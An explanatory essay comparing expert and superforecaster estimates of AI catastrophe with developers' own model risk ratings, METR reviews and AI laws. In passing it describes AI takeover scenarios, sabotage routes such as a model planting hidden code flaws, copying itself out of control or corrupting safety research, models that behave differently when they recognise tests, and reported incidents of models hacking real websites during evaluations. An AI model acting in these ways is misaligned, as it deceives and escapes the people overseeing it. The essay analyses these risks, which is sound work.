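# Comparing field-wide forecasts of AI catastrophe with risk figures for a single AI model

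## What panels forecast when they forecast AI catastrophe

A field-wide forecast of AI catastrophe is the probability that AI from any developer will cause a stated harm by a stated date. Since 2022, researchers have collected such forecasts from AI specialists, generalists with a record of accurate prediction, and the public. Companies that build AI models publish similar assessments of the risk from their own current models, mostly in words such as "very low". These assessments are called per-model figures here, whether they are expressed in words or numbers.

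In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert on its panel gave a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, supposing that AI advances rapidly up to 2030. A developer may call the risk from its newest model very low in the same month. Both assessments can be right, because the panel's forecast covers every AI system that anyone builds by 2100, while the developer's rating covers one system that a successor may replace within a year. Whether either can still serve as a check on the other depends on exactly what the panels' organisers asked.

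### Four kinds of probability

A *probability over a horizon*, such as "5% by 2100", is the chance that an event happens at least once before a given date. The figure depends on the date, so the same forecaster can consistently give 5% by 2100 and 0.3% by 2030.

The *annual hazard* is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, the median expert put the annual hazard of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. If that hazard stayed constant, the risk over ten years would be about 3%.

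A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an event if something else happens. The same experts' median rose to 1.5% a year on the assumption that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, acquire several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Such a figure does not by itself show what the condition would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of people who ask how the economy will do if the Democrats win an election. They usually want to know how the victory would affect the economy, but the forecast may also reflect whatever led to the victory, such as a recession already under way.

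*Marginal risk* is the risk with a given model in the world minus the risk without it, assuming other developers' systems exist in both cases. If the chance of some disaster is 2.00% without the model and 2.01% with it, the marginal risk is 0.01 percentage points, and the total risk is about 200 times that.

The large panels of 2022 to 2026 asked for the probability of AI catastrophe within a given period and for conditional forecasts, but did not ask how much risk a particular model adds.

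### Forecasts of mass death, and the gap between forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the first large exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts in various fields and 80 superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, mostly short-range ones about geopolitics and economics. Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams, and the organisers gave prizes for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Because forecasts about the year 2100 can't be checked for decades, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions, which rewards participants for accurately predicting what other participants will answer.

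The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years and asked about extinction separately. The median superforecaster gave an AI catastrophe a 0.01% chance by 2030 and a 2.13% chance by 2100. For extinction through AI, the superforecasters' medians were 0.0001% and 0.38%. The median AI expert put extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 nearly twice as likely as an AI one, at 4%. Their estimate of AI extinction more than quadrupled on the assumption that AI of roughly human generality arrives by 2070, which suggests that their estimates were low in large part because they doubted the technology would advance that far. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the numbers are now mainly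 of historical interest.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring as limits of expert surveys. Framing had a large effect in the tournament's side survey of the public, where the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, when the organisers changed how they asked the question. Selection bias may also have affected the tournament, since 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, in which extinction risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number that respondents have just seen. Four of the seven earlier estimates in the background reading on AI were 5%, and one critic suspected that the experts had stayed close to that number. They may have, but the superforecasters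 had access to the same list and ended at 0.38%, so the list alone cannot explain the whole gap between the groups.

To find the source of the disagreement, the Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify why. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 "concerned" participants, all of them domain experts, and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, read, argued and revised their forecasts of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, under a strict definition discussed below. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Haste is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Even the small movement was partly due to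 outside events, as three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change the forecasts of one or both sides. The crux most likely to bring the sides together was whether ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and is now called METR, would find that AI systems could act autonomously in certain ways, including avoiding being shut down. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030. The two groups differed on how long AI would take to surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems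 would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. These are mostly beliefs about future systems and institutions, so even learning a great deal about the models on sale in 2023 could have given a participant little reason to change their forecast.

### The 2026 panel

The most detailed recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since 2025. The same people answer repeated surveys, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes may help separate real changes of mind from noise. Besides AI experts, the panel includes about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the organisers reweight to represent the United States.

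Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its questions defined a global catastrophe as one that kills, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. With a world population above eight billion, that means more than 800 million deaths. The panel forecast the probability of such a catastrophe from any cause and of one caused by AI, and gave some of the forecasts under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) includes forecasts made without any assumption about AI progress.

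| Median expert, Wave 9 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, no assumption about progress | – | 4.2% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, rapid progress | – | – | 15% |

The median expert's "10% by 2100" can mean the chance of an AI catastrophe if AI progress is rapid, or the overall chance of a catastrophe from any source, including war and pandemics. If no pace of progress is assumed, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. How much weight the rapid-scenario forecast deserves depends on how likely rapid progress is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's previous wave, which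 addressed the timing of that scenario.

The Forecasting Research Institute sums up the difference between the scenarios as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve, though both numbers are very small. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed on whether a disaster would reach the threshold, and some expected smaller warning events to lead to protective rules first. The fivefold figure also compares two conditional forecasts, so it has the same problem as the election example. A world that gets rapid AI by 2030 probably differs from a slow one in other ways too, such as how intensely companies or states compete, and those differences may account for part of the extra risk. The Institute claims only that the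 scenarios let it "partially identify" the risk that rapid progress adds.

For every respondent it also divided the forecast of AI catastrophe by the forecast of catastrophe from any cause. The median expert's ratio was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Experts with high ratios argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those with low ratios considered the main non-AI dangers substantial on their own. They disagree partly about how to classify deaths. If an AI system helps someone make a pathogen, or two armies with AI-assisted command systems start a nuclear war by accident, one forecaster may count the deaths under AI and another under biology or war, even if both expect the same number of disasters. Subtracting one median from another is crude, but it leaves about five percentage points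 for other causes by 2100 both under rapid progress (15 less 10) and without an assumption about the pace of progress (10 less 5). If the experts expected advanced AI to prevent many pandemics or wars, that remainder should be smaller under rapid progress.

Wave 10, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, turned to the benefits of AI, including fewer deaths from disease and a ten-year gain in life expectancy under rapid progress. A newer set of catastrophe forecasts comes from AI models. For the Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) dashboard, leading models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities every week. The Institute reports that on 10 September 2026, the median of four such models for a catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050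 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two figures are well above the human experts' 2% and 5%. For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 5, to 7.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Institute describes the human panel's question only as similar, not as identical. The two sets of forecasts are also probably not independent, because a model that searches the web may find the panel's published medians.

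### How the definition of catastrophe moves the answer

In the same wave, the panel also forecast whether a much less severe outcome would occur before the end of 2050, an event driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The experts gave 2% for a global catastrophe by the same year, so changing only the outcome raised their forecast about thirtyfold. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happens, has a 50% chance of coming by 2035 and a 25% chance of coming by 2031. They most often had in mind either errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. A single air crash can kill more than 50 people, so the 62%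 and the 2% are compatible forecasts of very different events.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, falls between those two thresholds. It surveyed 272 experts in three Delphi rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi survey, participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, see those of their peers and may then revise their own. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts included academics, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk practitioners from banks and other large companies. They considered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to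 how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030 (MIT FutureTech). Under "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risk to their existing practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Among the leading risks, "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI with abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-proliferation, had the highest chance, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

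The median expert in Wave 9 gives AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, about a seventieth of the Delphi study's 21.5% over nearly the same period. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two surveys define catastrophe. In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm of civilisational scale to intangible goods such as democratic norms or privacy. A million deaths is less than an eight-hundredth of the toll Wave 9 requires, and the financial threshold requires no deaths. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. Only part of those losses would count as harm from AI, but the Delphi question concerned harm "over the next 5 years", and experts could reasonably have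 read it as covering accumulated losses as well as a single disaster.

Saeri and colleagues concede in footnotes that the thresholds may not be equivalent, since a lasting authoritarian takeover might be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to one million, and that experts may have had different routes to harm in mind. They call 10% a reference level for comparing the risks and warn that a small change in the scale's wording could move a risk above or below that level. The summary on MIT's site puts more weight on the number, saying that most established risk governance frameworks would count a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable". Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) emphasised deaths, reporting a 20% chance that AI acquires dangerous abilities with weapons or does harm on a scale that "could kill millions". The University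 of Queensland's own announcement (2026) had listed deaths, financial losses and the collapse of democracy as alternatives.

The Delphi figures are also means, whereas the other panels report medians. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%. The 24 Delphi risks also overlap, so nobody can add them up. As Saeri and colleagues point out, an AI that helps to synthesise a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If eighteen risks of 10% each were independent, the chance that at least one comes about would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but these risks are far from independent.

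The worst outcome that many people fear from AI need not kill everyone, or even most people, so a forecast's definition of catastrophe can exclude it. The adversarial collaboration defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the human population stays below one million for at least a million years. A critic told the organisers that this definition would miss most cases of AI takeover. AI systems might seize power by force, kill hundreds of millions of people or more, and leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources. The economy would still grow enormously, though for the AIs' purposes, and the population would never fall below a million. Or the systems might gain control of one AI company, ally themselves with a powerful state and gather influence until mass killing would serve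 no purpose. Humanity would permanently lose control of its future in both cases, but neither would meet the definition. The critic thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes that AI takeover might cause. A forecaster who shared that view and put the risk of such a catastrophe at 20% would have to answer 5%.

The organisers replied that they had wanted something closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but could not turn it into criteria that a judge could apply. Their concerned advisers had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. As a check, the organisers had also asked about the death of more than 60% of humans within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned median was 32% and the sceptical median 1%, compared with 20% and 0.12% on the main question. The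 broader outcome multiplied the sceptics' median by about eight and the concerned group's by 1.6, but a very large gap remained. Some people in the concerned camp seem to have expected takeover to end in collapse more often than the critic did, or to have read the definition less literally.

A further question asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. This question was too broad, since a world in which people willingly hand decisions to AI advisers that serve them well might count as displacement, but few would call it a catastrophe. The critic proposed asking whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to, and the organisers thought this a helpful direction. The two camps came close to agreement when the forecast covered a much wider range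 of outcomes and a much longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would lead to extinction, a halving of the population or very low average well-being over the next thousand years.

Wave 9's threshold differs again, in that it would include the violent takeover story if more than a tenth of humanity died within five years but would exclude the bloodless one. Wave 9 had a separate question about a turn to authoritarian government, which could make a risk "catastrophic" in the Delphi study. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of today's eight largest democracies by economic size become authoritarian by 2040. That outcome would count toward the forecast of AI catastrophe only if mass death followed.

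### What every field-wide number includes

Whatever its threshold for catastrophe, a field-wide forecast includes models that nobody has built yet, and over long horizons those models account for most of the forecast risk. Wave 9's median expert put the risk from AI at 5% by 2100 and 0.3% by the end of 2030, about a sixteenth of the total. For the tournament's superforecasters, the risk before 2030 was under half a per cent of the total. The AI models on the Institute's dashboard put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12.3% by 2100 and 0.01% within twelve months, less than a thousandth of the century's risk. These ratios are rough because they compare medians, but they show that little of a forecast for 2100 concerns the period in which today's models are the newest. A present model could contribute to later risk, for instance if copies stay in use or if it helps to build its successors,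 but a panel's total does not separate out that contribution.

The number also covers every developer and everyone who uses AI. Wave 9's forecasters mentioned infrastructure errors and military systems, which depend on power companies and armies as much as on the firms that train the models. Some of the danger comes from the field as a whole rather than from any single company. In the Delphi study, "competitive dynamics", a race that pressures developers or states to release unsafe systems, had a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. A developer could test its own model carefully without finding any of this danger.

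Forecasters also account for future safeguards and laws. Those in Wave 9 who expected warning events to lead to protective rules gave lower numbers on that basis, though the rules do not yet exist. The same panel put the chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not meet its criterion because the models were already out, but anyone forecasting catastrophe by 2050 implicitly assumes some steps of this kind. The experts' 2% is thus an estimate of the risk that remains after companies and governments have responded to it, including with measures they may take only because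 a model has alarmed them.

Saeri and colleagues avoided part of this by asking every question under two scenarios. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached 10%. In the second scenario, where organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against AI risks, five stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, and all 24 stayed above 5%. Comparing the scenarios gives some idea of how much the experts expect safeguards to achieve across the whole field, but not how much they expect from any one developer's safeguards.

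## What developers report about their own models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published estimates of the catastrophic risk from its own models since October 2025. In the first, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic had in use that summer. They considered misaligned actions, which a model takes on its own against its makers' intentions. They judged the risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". They wrote the report as practice for obligations that might arise under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities. A rewritten policy made such reports regular from 24 February 2026. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the reports "quantify risk" across its deployed models, though the ratings are in words.

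### Four threats, rated in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is the first report under the new policy. It covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use, but most of the analysis concerns Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Anthropic planned to publish a new report every three to six months, and the second came out in August.

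| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage: a model tampers with the systems or decisions of an organisation that uses it (renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" by August) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research: AI speeds up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power or creates further dangers | Very low | Low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon, in the hands of individuals or small groups with limited resources | Very low but not negligible | February's rating revised to low |
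| Novel chemical or biological weapons, in the hands of better-resourced groups | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The ratings consider both what the models can do and the safeguards around them. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 knew a great deal of biology and chemistry, but it also considered the automatic filters that block dangerous answers, the rewards it pays to people who find ways around those filters, and its controls against theft of the model. For automated research, it relied mainly on the model's limits. Opus 4.6 could carry out long software tasks to a high standard, but the company judged it far from able to do all the work of a research team.

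In February, Anthropic gave its highest risk rating, "low", to novel weapons, although it judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make them and could not give novices enough help to do so. The company called this threat inherently uncertain and said the damage could far exceed that of COVID-19. "Low" therefore seems to reflect uncertainty and severity as well as likelihood, which makes it hard to translate into a probability. Because it considered all four risks low, Anthropic concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

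### Risk over and above other developers, and risk if all were alike

For each threat, Anthropic addresses both the marginal risk of its own systems and what it calls "absolute" risk, meaning the risk across the industry if every AI developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The two can differ greatly. If a would-be poisoner could get equally good help from five other companies, Anthropic's model might add almost nothing to the danger, even though the help available from all six could still make the world dangerous.

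Industry-wide absolute risk describes a hypothetical industry in which every developer is as careful as Anthropic and has only models like Anthropic's present ones. Panels forecast risk from the real industry, where some developers are more careful than Anthropic and others less so. Even if industry-wide absolute risk were expressed as a percentage, it could therefore differ widely from a panel's figure.

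The summary table in the February report gives each threat a single overall rating, so "very low" could refer to the risk Anthropic adds, the risk from an industry of companies like it, or both.

### Sabotage now, catastrophe later

The sabotage threat differs from the other three because the harm is a higher chance of a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways a model might raise that chance. The model might do poor work on safety research without anyone noticing, or deliberately corrupt it. It might plant hidden flaws in code, or tamper with training data, to help a future misaligned model. It might copy itself out of the company's control, or keep running inside the company without permission. It might also undermine research at another AI developer or distort the decisions of a major government.

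Opus 4.6's actions could lead to deaths years after the model is retired. If it planted a flaw in 2026 that let a different system escape control in 2040, the flaw would fall within the period the February report covers, but the catastrophe would happen long after that period ended. A panel forecasting catastrophe by 2050 would include that disaster but might not trace it back to Opus 4.6, and a panel forecasting only to 2030 would leave it out.

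Anthropic is most concerned with sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, a relative 50% or more. A developer would need a field-wide forecast to convert that into percentage points. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100, so a 50% increase from successful sabotage would add 2.5 percentage points. If a given model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of committing such sabotage, it would add 0.0025 percentage points to the century's risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is hypothetical because Anthropic publishes no such probability, and the panel's definition of catastrophe may not match the company's.

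The threat Anthropic assessed also became narrower during 2026. In February it included "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assessed the company's next major model, excluded honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. Panels do not exclude these, and the Institute's experts clearly had errors in critical infrastructure in mind.

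### From "very low" to "low"

The April update concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic used heavily and offered to a few customers. The company divided the risk into the chance that the model would attempt something harmful and the chance that the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. It dropped the two routes through other organisations because few outsiders had access. Mythos Preview seemed to be the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, but it was also much more capable than its predecessors and worked with less supervision. Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

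That rating indicates that the risk rose but not by how much, since the same words could describe a rise of a tenth or a tripling. Anthropic added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Three days later, in a revised version of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic clarified that it meant risks from failures similar to those it had seen in Mythos Preview, not every future risk of misalignment.

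Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the period up to 15 July and focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its misalignment risk rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating for automated research had also gone up since February. According to a Benzinga report carried by Webull, Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

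In the August report, Anthropic also set out a formula for misalignment risk. It distinguishes misalignment that the company already knows about from two kinds that it may have missed: "pervasive" misalignment, which would show up across a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones. For each of the three, as the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, the risk is a product:

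risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total is the sum of the three products, plus the risk from routes Anthropic hasn't thought of and from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose. Anthropic then argues for values, expressed in words, for most of the terms. For instance, it considers unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

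There is no agreed rule for multiplying such phrases, and institutions define them differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%, while American intelligence analysts are told to use it for 5% to 20%. If safeguards would prevent 60% of the harm from this kind of misalignment, the expected loss is 0.4% of the harm it would do without them if "very unlikely" means 1%, 4% if it means 10%, and 8% if it means 20%. Readers who accept every step of Anthropic's argument could therefore reach results that differ by a factor of twenty.

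thezvi calls the formula an accounting identity, true by definition but of little use unless someone can measure the terms. He also disputes the value given to the safeguards, since pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed would mean that the monitoring had already failed. Much of the argument depends on the claim that today's models are unlikely to be able to hide misaligned behaviour, so that Anthropic would have seen signs of it. In reply, thezvi points to 141,006 occasions on which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet during an evaluation, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. The company discovered this only in a later review that events at OpenAI had prompted. That is a strong objection to the claim that Anthropic would notice. It says less about whether the models can hide their behaviour, because the company may simply not have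 looked.

thezvi concludes that Anthropic's overall risk rating could not have been below "low", because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and a sum of risks can't be smaller than any of its parts. Anthropic seems to have reasoned differently. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal documents. According to that review, senior staff had argued on both sides of the decision.

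Anthropic changed its February rating for known types of weapon from very low to low for another reason, a gap in its safeguards that it had not known about when it made the assessment. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. After discovering the gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the contractors' messages. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, but thought it more likely than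 before that other weaknesses of the same kind remained undiscovered.

A rating can also stay the same while the assessment behind it changes. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not help well-resourced groups make novel weapons. The Next Web reports that by August the company thought its models might give relevant groups significant help. The rating was still low, and the models did not cross Anthropic's threshold for this threat. The company had revised that threshold in May, from AI that could "significantly help" such groups to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about. thezvi accepts that substitution for experts is the main danger but worries that the company now considers nothing else.

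Cyberattacks are not among the four threats, even though cybersecurity incidents led Anthropic to raise the misalignment rating. thezvi understands the argument that such attacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but he thinks the company has to deal with them in practice. Even the sum of Anthropic's ratings would therefore leave out a route to harm that panels of forecasters take into account.

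### METR's reviews

METR, the group that tests AI models, reviewed two of Anthropic's assessments in the first half of 2026. In March, METR (2026) examined a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had published shortly before the company-wide one. METR saw an unredacted version and agreed that the risk of catastrophic outcomes substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. METR disagreed most about the alignment tests, which may miss bad behaviour if the model recognises that it is being tested. It knew of some minor misbehaviour the tests had missed and suspected there was more.

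METR (2026) was more critical of the section on automated research. It found that the evidence in the February report did not adequately support the "very low" rating, and said it would probably have disagreed with the rating on this evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, question wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before automating all of it. METR nevertheless agreed with the rating, because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any important field.

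Anthropic planned changes to the report in response. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) no longer objected to how the evidence was presented, but still faulted the argument. An outside review can take long enough that a more capable model arrives before it is finished, and METR pointed out that neither Anthropic's conclusion nor its own applied to Mythos Preview, which was already in use.

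In both cases METR gave weight to what had happened since the release. It was more confident in its judgement about sabotage because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. The absence of a catastrophe over such a short time is almost no evidence of safety, since even a risk of 1% a year leaves a 99.9% chance of four weeks without one. The absence of lesser incidents is better evidence, because a dangerous model would probably cause many of them before it caused a disaster. This evidence is largely public, so a forecasting panel could use it too, but the panel would not have access to Anthropic's unredacted reports and internal material.

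In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August assessment on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text. They say it redacted nothing, and that they made small wording changes in response to its comments without altering any conclusion. They agreed to the review before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

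### Capability levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead publish ratings of what their models can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the "Critical" level could create new ones. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company assesses whether its models have reached these levels.

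A capability level describes what a model could contribute to harm without safeguards, while Anthropic's overall ratings estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had placed the model at the Critical level, and it began a limited release within days. "Critical" at OpenAI and "low" at Anthropic don't show that Astra is the riskier system, because a very capable model behind strong safeguards may pose less risk than a weaker model with no limits on who can use it or how.

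None of these ratings is a numerical probability that a specific model will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic comes closest, because it estimates the risk itself and breaks the misalignment part into factors that could each be given a number. Turning OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels into risk estimates would require further information, such as how many people would try to misuse the model and how often the safeguards would stop them.

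### What the law requires

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI, describes company policies such as Anthropic's as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, which all came later.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with an advanced model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish the framework they use to assess these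 risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of the assessment. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The threshold in California's SB 53 is far lower than the panels' thresholds. The 800 million deaths in the Institute's 2026 question are sixteen million times as many. The same panel also answered a question about lesser disasters, which used almost the same number of deaths as SB 53 but included a broader range of causes and covered every developer.

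"Materially contribute" is also different from marginal risk. A model that gave expert help to a terrorist could contribute materially to an attack even if another company's model would have given the same help. The marginal risk might then be close to zero, but the harm would still count under the law. The requirement of a single incident narrows what counts, because it excludes damage that builds up over years from many small events. It is also hard to apply to Anthropic's sabotage threat, because the eventual disaster might involve a different model from the one that made it possible.

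SB 53 does not require developers to report a probability. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a regulator would find it hard to prove that "very low" was false. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves the statutory definition to other documents. Anthropic (2026) lists a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on its transparency pages. A "low" rating in a Risk Report therefore does not describe the chance of an incident with 51 victims, which could meet the statutory definition.

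New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it largely into line with California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not require a numerical probability of catastrophe either.

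The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate". Signatories must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept, using measurable criteria. These criteria refer mainly to what a model can do, so a company can meet the requirement without naming a maximum probability of disaster.

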